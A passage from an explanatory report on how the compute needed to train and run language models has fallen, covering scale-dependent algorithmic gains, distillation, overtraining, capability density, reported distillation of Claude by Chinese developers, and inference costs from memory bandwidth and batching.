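Multiplying these savings, which were measured in separate ablations, overstates progress. Putting back four old components one at a time gives increases in compute that multiply to a factor of 3.55, but a model with all four needed only 1.33 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably do worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

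Even with other papers' estimates for inventions they didn't test, they could explain less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold reduction in compute at this small scale. So they trained models of different sizes to see whether the savings grew with model size, and found that the savings from one invention did.

Before 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and carry a running memory forward. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve to each design, with C for training compute and 1.9 as the loss that no amount of training removes:

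- LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 / C^0.067
- Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 / C^0.093

Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. This gain is scale-dependent, meaning that the saving is larger for larger models, whereas the four smaller improvements were worth about the same at every size tested.

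The second scale-dependent change corrected a mistake in how developers divided compute between model size and training data. A 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan advised them to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow together, a rule named "Chinchilla" after their model. The two rules perform almost equally up to about 10²⁰ FLOP. With the hypothetical developer's 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the 2020 rule would produce a model with 4.4 trillion parameters trained on only 225 billion tokens. By the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, the 2022 rule could match that model with about one thirty-seventh of the compute. Ho and colleagues had estimated only a two- to fourfold gain from the same correction for the leading models of their time.

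In the latest version of the paper, all the changes together reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3,360 by 2023, equivalent to halving it every 11 months. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the gain. The remaining 12% is a factor of about 2.7, roughly the 1.33 from the four smaller improvements multiplied by an assumed 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token.

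### How firm the total is

The largest transformers in these experiments had 29 million parameters and used around 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to models a million times larger, so a small error in an exponent greatly changes the estimated gain. Varying the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total gain by 2023 of between 485-fold and 35,860-fold, even when the curve is fixed to match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Without that constraint, the range is 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every case, so their share is much better established than the total.

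The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because engineers have spent years learning to tune large transformers, while few people have tried to scale up an LSTM. Better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap.

Steven Byrnes uses these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which takes a sceptical look at where the gains came from. Byrnes credits much of the gain to the transformer and treats most other design settings as close to optimal from the start, apart from the mistake that the Chinchilla rule fixed. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that Gundlach and colleagues tested six inventions when the field has produced more than 40. It cites methods used in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, such as dividing a model into 256 small "experts" and using eight of them for each token.

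The objection has some merit, especially for progress since 2023, which the 3,360-fold figure doesn't cover. For earlier years, omitted inventions could explain part of the 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000. But several items on the list, including a way of compressing the model's working memory, mainly make models cheaper to run rather than to train. A long list of inventions is also weak evidence of a large total gain, because the four smaller improvements achieved little together.

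### Why 21,400-fold can shrink to 155-fold

An earlier version of the paper extended the calculation to 2025 and found a 21,400-fold efficiency gain since 2017, assuming that compute grew as it did historically, to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for a typical notable model. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the same inventions give only a 155-fold gain if the compute budget stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP, enough to train a model of roughly 90 million parameters. The first figure means that efficiency doubled every 7 months, or grew 3.5-fold a year, and the second that it doubled every 13 months, or grew 1.9-fold a year.

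Both figures describe the same inventions, but they differ because the transformer's advantage grows with the compute budget. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain also comes from the switch to transformers. A developer with a fixed small budget who had already switched by 2018 would therefore have gained very little since, at least from the changes that Gundlach and colleagues counted.

The choice of starting point has an equally large effect. If developers trained mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute every year but invented nothing new, their methods would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same methods would stay twice as efficient and show no improvement. A steady exponential trend in algorithmic efficiency therefore does not prove that developers are steadily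 producing new ideas.

Forethought suspects that the paper still understates how much of the efficiency gain depends on scale. The paper treats the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant factor of 2, but one later study estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The two studies disagree widely about the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute.

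This distortion is worst over long periods. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. A company that compares this quarter's methods with last quarter's uses transformers in both, so it doesn't count the invention of the transformer as new progress. Compute also grows much less in a quarter than in a decade, so scale-dependence should inflate the result less. If Davidson's guess about company practice is right, internal figures would be a better guide to current progress than the historical totals, but companies haven't published them in enough detail to confirm this.

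### What loss leaves out

All of these estimates use loss measured before the second stage of training, in which developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for solving problems correctly. Much of the recent improvement in reasoning came from this stage, and loss doesn't measure that improvement.

OpenAI's models show how much this can matter. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on figures released by OpenAI and Anthropic, lists each model's loss alongside its score on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmarks.

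| Model | Loss on OpenAI's measure | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four, but both reasoning models score higher on the index. Three of Anthropic's Sonnet models, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all have the same loss, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5. A study based on loss would show almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, although reasoning models cost more to run.

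Studies that use benchmark scores can detect these gains and find faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in December 2025, places models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale of capability. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

The highest figure comes from the post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which suggests that the compute needed to match an ability some model already has might fall 60-fold a year. The rate varies with the level of ability. In the discussion below the post, one participant cites slopes for three middling levels that work out at 16- to 26-fold a year. The same participant considers the results too high as a measure of efficiency, because newer models are more likely to have been tuned for the benchmarks, exposed to the questions, or given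 reasoning training.

Catching up should be quicker than leading. A follower knows the ability is achievable, can read about some of the methods, and can train on text that stronger models generated. The leader had none of these advantages, and may also have used more compute than necessary in order to get there first.

| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|
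| Gundlach and colleagues, earlier version | Loss, with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 2017–2025 | 1.9-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, latest version | Loss, with compute growing as it did historically, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on two collections of text, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability across many benchmarks | About 6-fold |
| *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | An ability that another model already has | Up to 60-fold |

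The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, suggests that small models can still improve quickly. Entrants train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight GPUs, and they cut the time from 45 minutes in mid-2024 to under three minutes by early 2025. This 15-fold gain, with no increase in scale, seems hard to reconcile with a rate of 1.9-fold a year. But the contest measures time, so it rewards software that keeps the chips busier as well as methods that need less arithmetic. The entrants also optimised for one small model, and some of their methods may not work on larger ones.

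*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reviews this literature and finds that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. The benchmark estimates are more relevant to how much compute it takes to reproduce an existing ability, though leaked questions probably inflate them. A two- to threefold gain a year is more plausible for better methods in the first stage of training alone, and the gain is smaller for very small models.

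### Frontier models with less than 10²⁶ operations

Outsiders have had to infer most of these savings in compute from published papers. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published the loss of its models since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been so rapid in recent years that it accounted for most of the growth in capability, and that total training compute had become a much poorer guide to a model's ability than the model's loss.

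Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the company has clarified that this includes reinforcement learning. By comparison, Our World in Data reports that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so the upper end of that trend rests on few observations.

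Outside guesses about the compute used to train Claude had been too high. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, had estimated 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the initial training of the Opus 4 models and has now lowered that estimate. Nesov also points out that "most" allows for the possibility that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Kaplan goes further and suggests that a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. This is compatible with the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that most of the gains depended on growing compute. A budget of 10²⁶ FLOP is 500 times the largest one in their calculation, so a developer at that level already has most of the benefit of the scale-dependent methods. Anthropic's recent progress also includes reinforcement learning, which Gundlach and colleagues leave out.

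Anthropic has not published the compute used to train each model, so outsiders cannot turn the statement into a yearly rate. The figures also support a policy Anthropic favors. Some American laws apply only to models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and since June 2026 Anthropic has been calling for a threshold of 10²⁵. That is a reason to want the full numbers, but not much reason to doubt the statement, because retracting it would embarrass the company.

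### Whether better data counts

Some of the improvement comes from better training data. Developers remove duplicated pages, filter out junk and add text from which models learn more per token. Ho and colleagues automatically count this as algorithmic progress, since a model that learns more from each token has more effective data. Gundlach and colleagues left data improvements out of their experiments because losses measured on different collections of text are not comparable.

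They do cite evidence about its size. One team claimed a tenfold saving in compute from a carefully filtered dataset, but in its own tests, at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another. A threefold gain would explain much of the gap between 3,360 and 22,000, but it might not last as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, claims that filtering helps when compute is scarce and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, better data helps small models most, unlike the transformer, which helps large models most.

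Savings from better data should count as reductions in training compute. If a cleaner dataset halves the compute needed for the same ability, the developer saves just as much as if a better model design had done so. Data that itself takes compute to produce is harder to account for. Suppose a developer spends 10²⁴ FLOP having a large model write practice problems, and then needs 10²⁴ FLOP less to train a new model. The new model's training run looks more efficient, but the developer has saved no compute overall unless it uses the problems again. Published figures for training compute often don't make clear whether they include the compute used to produce data.

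Data chosen to resemble a particular test should not count, for the same reason that leaked questions distort the price estimates.

### The compute that research itself needs

Developers find better methods through experiments, which run on the same chips as their other work. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to explore ideas, generate data and run reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore keep each training run below 10²⁶ FLOP while its total use of compute grew rapidly.

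Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt to show how the two inputs combine:

rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. Doubling labour without adding compute speeds up progress only 1.46-fold, because the extra ideas have to wait for chips to test them on. A company that lost half its research compute would need 1.76 times as much labour to keep the same pace. The exponents behind these figures are assumptions, but the general point that each input limits the other doesn't depend on their exact values.

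METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that a company has a strong reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive, and that accounting for this lowers AI's share to less than 50%. On this account, a good part of the acceleration came from more compute.

Research also gets harder as the easy gains run out. Developers can remove duplicated text from their training data or correct the balance between parameters and data only once. In the earlier paper, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort yields 1.07 doublings of efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At the lower end, for efficiency to keep growing at a steady rate, cumulative research effort would have to grow about 2.2 times as fast. The calculation leaves out the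 need for chips to run experiments, so steady growth may be harder to sustain than it implies.

Scale-dependent methods also make research more expensive because small experiments may not reveal them. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A group that can only afford the smaller test would see at most a 10% gain, which a poor learning rate could easily erase, and may well drop the idea. At the larger scale, even a poorly implemented version of the design would beat a well-tuned ordinary model.

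## Distillation and longer training of smaller models

Spending more on training can pay off if it produces a smaller model that costs less to run. Developers can train the small model to imitate a larger one (distillation) or train it on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends (overtraining). Either way, the price of a given ability falls, but the total compute used for training may well rise.

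### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

In ordinary training, a model learns only which token came next. If a lease reads "rent is payable on the first day of each month", the penalty at the last word depends only on the probability the model gave to "month". A large model already trained on many leases might give 90% to "month", 9% to "quarter" and 1% to "year". Those probabilities provide extra information by showing that "quarter" would also have made sense.

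Distillation passes this information on. The large model is the teacher and the small one is the student. The developer runs both on the same text, compares their probabilities for every possible next token, and adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher stays as it is. For each position in the text:

p(k) = exp(z_k/τ) ÷ Σ exp(z_j/τ)

distillation loss = −τ² × Σ p_T(k) × ln p_S(k)

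Here z_k is a model's raw score for token k, p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and the sums cover the whole vocabulary. The temperature, τ, controls how much the unlikely answers count. Raising it from 1 to 2 turns the teacher's 90%, 9% and 1% into about 70%, 22% and 7%. A higher temperature also shrinks the corrections to the student by roughly 1/τ², and the factor τ² makes up for that. Developers can mix this loss with the ordinary one:

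total loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × distillation loss

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the name "distillation" and the use of temperature in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They credit Rich Caruana and collaborators with showing earlier that a small model could absorb what a large group of models had learned. In a test on handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the version with 146 errors had none of the standard protections against memorising its training data. A second test gives stronger evidence. They removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images, and after they corrected a single setting it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.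 It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to other digits.

### Learning from a teacher's written answers

A developer can also have the teacher write answers and train the student on that text in the ordinary way. This passes on less information per token than the teacher's probabilities would, but the developer needs only the text.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known case of distillation. R1 is a reasoning model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek collected 800,000 samples of its output and used them to train several smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families.

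| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| 32 billion, reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

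The smallest student beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics by a wide margin, but scored far below it in science and coding. The 32-billion-parameter student came closest to R1, but it saves little arithmetic because R1 uses only 37 billion parameters per token. Its main advantage is that it needs about a twentieth of the memory, so it runs on much less hardware.

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without a teacher. It did worse than the distilled model on every test. R1's precursor trained for 10,400 steps, making 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. A distilled model doesn't have to repeat this trial and error because it learns from the teacher's outputs.

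### Overtraining

The Chinchilla rule of roughly 20 training tokens per parameter minimises the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, but does not include the compute needed to run it. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and inference takes about 2N FLOP per token. A smaller N therefore reduces the compute needed for both, while a larger D increases only training compute.

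| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 1,875 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Compute per token served (FLOP) | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |

If the two models are equally good, the smaller one uses less compute overall once it has served about 1.1 trillion tokens, because it takes 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP more to train but 1.24 × 10¹¹ FLOP less to serve each token. At the 100 billion tokens a day that OpenAI once generated, reaching that total would take 11 days.

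The assumption that the two models are equally good is nearly right. The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues gives a loss of 1.937 for the larger model and 1.949 for the smaller one. The smaller model would need about 26 trillion training tokens to match the larger one, and the compute it saves in use would offset the extra training compute after it had served 5.3 trillion tokens. Serving that many would still take less than two months at OpenAI's old rate.

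The example exaggerates what overtraining alone can achieve, because by the same formula the 70-billion-parameter model is too large for its data. A model with about 30 billion parameters would reach the same loss as the 70-billion-parameter model with the least training compute. Compared with that 30-billion-parameter model, the 8-billion-parameter one needs roughly a quarter of the compute to run and 2.5 times as much to train.

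In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) added the cost of inference to the Chinchilla calculation. They found that a developer who expects around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends. They also trained 47 models and found that quality was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter. But they warn that formulas fitted to ordinary token-to-parameter ratios overestimate the benefit of extra tokens at extreme ratios, so 26 trillion tokens is probably too low.

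Small models also have a limit that more text cannot remove. In the formula, unlimited data brings the loss of a model with 8 billion parameters only down to 1.865, while the previous section's hypothetical model, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, reaches 1.858. A developer who wants that lower loss has to use a larger model or a better method.

### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

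In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated how far developers can cut inference compute by using more training compute. Changing the balance between parameters and data can cut inference compute about 5-fold, but takes about 16 times as much training compute. Pruning repeatedly removes the parameters with the smallest values and retrains the rest. For the largest image models they examined, it cut inference compute 10-fold with about five times the training compute. They doubted that savings from several techniques would fully add up, and put the practical limit for combined techniques at 100- to 1,000-fold.

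Conversely, a weaker model can match a stronger one by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. Villalobos and Atkinson expected that for most language tasks, 10 to 100 times as much inference compute could replace a tenfold increase in training compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), checks this estimate against reasoning models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while one trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude (MIRI gives 1.4), which fits the estimate. The difference in inference compute is probably smaller, since a model with less training usually has fewer parameters and so uses less compute per token.

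Generating 14 times as many tokens on every request is a poor choice for a seller with many users. It makes more sense for someone who needs a few very good answers and can't afford to train a stronger model. It works best on tasks where a computer can easily check the answers, such as formal proofs. For these tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson thought that 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute could replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

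A small model can lose its compute advantage if it has to answer each problem many times. The score of DeepSeek's smallest student rose from 28.9% to 52.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each mathematics problem. But 64 passes through the student's 1.5 billion parameters take as much arithmetic as one pass through 96 billion, and R1 uses 37 billion. The student still scores 27 points lower than R1, and it uses 2.6 times as much compute if its attempts are about as long as R1's.

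### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how much ability developers fit into each parameter. The work later became the cover article of *Nature Machine Intelligence* for 20 November 2025, as Tsinghua University announced. It defines a model's capability density as:

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

The effective number of parameters is the number a reference model would need to get the same benchmark scores. To find it, the team trained reference models with between 5 million and 800 million parameters and fitted curves linking size to loss and loss to score. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

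Across 29 open-weight models, the highest density doubled every 3.3 months, growing about 12-fold a year. It rose from below 0.1 for Meta's first Llama model, in February 2023, to about 3 for the best small models of 2024. Later work puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, or about 11-fold growth a year. If the trend held for every ability, the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability would fall just as fast.

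However, the measure counts overtraining as a gain in density. The reference models use a fixed 1 trillion training tokens, while Llama 3 used 15 trillion. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens matches an 82-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion, which gives it a density of about 10 without any new method. Xiao and colleagues report lower densities because they fitted their own curve, but they also attribute the growth largely to more and better training data. Developers achieved much of the rise in density by using more training compute.

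Another problem is that some developers, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, mix material resembling benchmark tests into their training data. This inflates measured density, just as it inflates the measured fall in prices. None of the five benchmarks Xiao and colleagues used was new, so developers had plenty of time to do this.

Of the pruned or distilled models they compared with the originals, only Google's Gemma-2-9B had a higher density. The rest had lost proportionally more ability than size, perhaps because their developers stopped training them too soon. Distillation could still be useful, because a developer choosing how to build a small model needs to know whether a distilled model beats an ordinary one of the same size, which this comparison doesn't test.

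### What small models lose

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) argues that density measures only one kind of ability. A better training method can teach a small model to reason or follow instructions, because these are procedures that apply to many cases, but an obscure fact, such as the year a minor museum opened, must be stored in the parameters. In earlier experiments that Li cites, language models could store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold at most 2 gigabytes of facts, and one with 70 billion can hold at most 17.5 gigabytes.

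Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on them. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variation between models. If the densing law applied to these questions, scores for models of the same size would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. They rose by 1.6 points a year, a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

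This result suggests that the densing law doesn't extend to rare facts. Li presents it as a refutation of the law, but didn't repeat the tests of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding that Xiao and colleagues used. The result still undermines the idea that a small model from 2026 can replace a large one from 2023 whenever their benchmark scores match. A small model may be enough for the law firm's summaries, because everything it needs is in the contract. It may fail on a question about an obscure precedent unless it can look the precedent up, which takes extra tokens.

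Mixture-of-experts designs avoid part of this loss. Li found that a model's total parameter count predicts its factual knowledge better than the number of parameters it uses for each token. A developer can therefore build a model that stores many facts but uses little arithmetic per token, though the chips need enough memory to hold the whole model.

Small models may also be less consistent. DeepSeek's smallest student gained a lot from voting, which means it could often find the right answer but not reliably. Small differences in reliability add up on long tasks, even between models that both do well on tests of single steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps in a row in 61% of its attempts, while one that is right 95% of the time does so in only 8%.

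### Who pays for the teacher

DeepSeek describes distillation as economical, but its comparison leaves out the cost of building R1. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, include the teacher. With the usual approximations, their formula for the total compute is:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the sizes of the student and teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens each trains on. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used to run the teacher over the student's training text, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher.

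Suppose a developer distils the 70-billion-parameter model into one with 8 billion parameters, using 1 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, running the teacher takes 1.4 × 10²³, and training the teacher took 5.9 × 10²³. The total is 7.8 × 10²³, slightly more than the 7.2 × 10²³ for overtraining a small model directly. A developer who already has the teacher needs 1.9 × 10²³. If the developer saves and reuses the teacher's probabilities, each further student takes 4.8 × 10²².

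Busbridge and colleagues reached the same conclusion from experiments on models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation beats ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. With enough data, ordinary training always catches up. Beyond some point, a better teacher makes the student worse because the student can no longer imitate it, an effect known as the capacity gap. These results concern loss on web text, so they don't rule out larger gains from copying a teacher's reasoning, as DeepSeek did.

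The price of a small model therefore doesn't have to cover the full cost of developing its abilities. The teacher's owner may recover that cost from customers who pay for the large model, or may never recover it. Part of the fall in the cost of running AI is thus a by-product of spending on frontier training. If that spending stopped, these savings would run out once small models had learned what they could from the last teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* likewise concludes that further advances may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

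Other savings, such as those from better chips and software, don't need a teacher model. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* gives another example, in which training efficiency on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, improved at least tenfold without distillation or text written by other models. Developers rarely publish how they trained their small models, so it is unknown how much of the overall price fall depends on teachers.

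### Distilling a competitor's model

Distillation can work with only the teacher model's written answers, so a developer can use another company's model as the teacher. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the developers allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

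According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind completed responses and to grade answers so that the grades could guide reinforcement learning. Anthropic also said that MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools, and that it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

In September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and other companies (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate in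 itself, and says that leading developers routinely distil their own models. It objects to using false accounts to copy a competitor's model in breach of that competitor's terms of service.

It is much clearer that the copying happened than how much it contributes. Anthropic says that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The volume of copied text suggests that it can't have replaced most of their training. If each of the 16 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, the total would be 80 billion, about half a per cent of the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3. A developer still has to build a capable base model before the copied text is much use.

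But a small amount of text can make a large difference at the end of training. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 samples scored 72.6% in competition mathematics, compared with 47.0% from reinforcement learning alone. The set of exchanges MiniMax allegedly collected is 16 times as large. At $10 per million tokens, even the full 80 billion tokens would have cost only $800,000. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the number it used to train its own student models, so they explain its progress less well. Copying could plausibly account for much of a model's skill at coding or using tools, but for very little of its general knowledge.

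A direct test would be to train the same model again without the copied text, which only the accused companies could do. Li offers outsiders a partial check, which is to see whether two models give the same wrong answers to obscure questions. If they do, they probably share an origin. This could reveal wholesale copying, but would probably miss a campaign aimed at coding, which needn't pass on any obscure facts.

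The same uncertainty affects the argument over American limits on chip sales to China. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that distillation could undercut those limits, because developers can draw on their rivals' abilities instead of building them from scratch. Anthropic, which supports the limits, replies that distillation on this scale also requires advanced chips. Both points can be true, because the student's developer avoids much of the search for good reasoning but still has to pay for the base model and for every later training run on the copied text.

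## Running the same model for less

The cost of running a model has fallen even when the model stays the same size. Chips that generate text spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, so most of the savings come from moving less data or doing more with each piece of data. Some of these methods work on any finished model, while others have to be included in a model's design before training.

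### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the last. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains that computing speed usually limits prefill, while memory speed limits decode. To generate one token for one user, the chip must read every parameter from memory and use each one for only one multiplication and addition. In prefill, it can read each parameter once and use it for thousands of tokens. *FengHuang* (2025) finds that decode moves about 100 times as much data per operation as prefill for Alibaba's Qwen3.

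Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple formula for the time a chip takes to generate the next token for each of b users:

time per step = max(p × N ÷ B, 2 × N × b ÷ C)

N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes per parameter, B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and C is the number of operations the chip performs per second. The first term is the time to read the parameters, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. The chip does both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two.

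A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, takes up 70 gigabytes. NVIDIA's H100 chip can read 3.35 terabytes a second from memory and perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. For each token it generates for a single user, it needs 21 milliseconds to read the parameters but only 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. The user therefore gets at most 48 tokens a second, and the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. The chip could process the law firm's 8,000-token contract in 0.6 seconds but would take 21 seconds to generate the 1,000-token summary. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, as Erdil assumes, the output costs about $11.60 per million tokens. Real chips are slower, and Erdil assumes that they sustain about 75% of their stated bandwidth.

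### Serving many users together

Batching spreads the cost of reading the parameters over many users, because the chip reads each parameter once and applies it to everyone's text before moving on. Extra users add no time until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, at b = p × C ÷ 2B, or about 300 users. Tokens would then cost 4 cents per million. Adding more users after that slows everyone down without making tokens cheaper.

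In practice, this chip would run out of memory long before it reached 300 users. The model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in an attention cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. For a model with the design of Meta's Llama 3 70B, the cache takes about 0.33 megabytes per token at 16 bits. The parameters fill 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. The other 10 can hold the cache for about 30,000 tokens, enough for three contracts and their summaries.

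Long texts also limit the gain from batching, because each user has a separate cache that the chip must read at every step. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that memory bandwidth therefore limits this part of the work at any batch size. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, Erdil calculates that the chip must read 36 gigabytes of cache for each new token when the text is 100,000 tokens long. Those reads alone cost $6.06 per million output tokens, however many users share the chip.

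Early serving software made the shortage of memory worse by reserving space for the longest answer each user might need. Paged memory instead allocates small blocks as the text grows. Kwon and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and reported two to four times the output of earlier systems with the same delay. The gain from batching diminishes as users are added. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment in which a sixfold increase in simultaneous requests, from 8 to 48, cut the cost per token 2.6-fold.

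### Fewer bits per number

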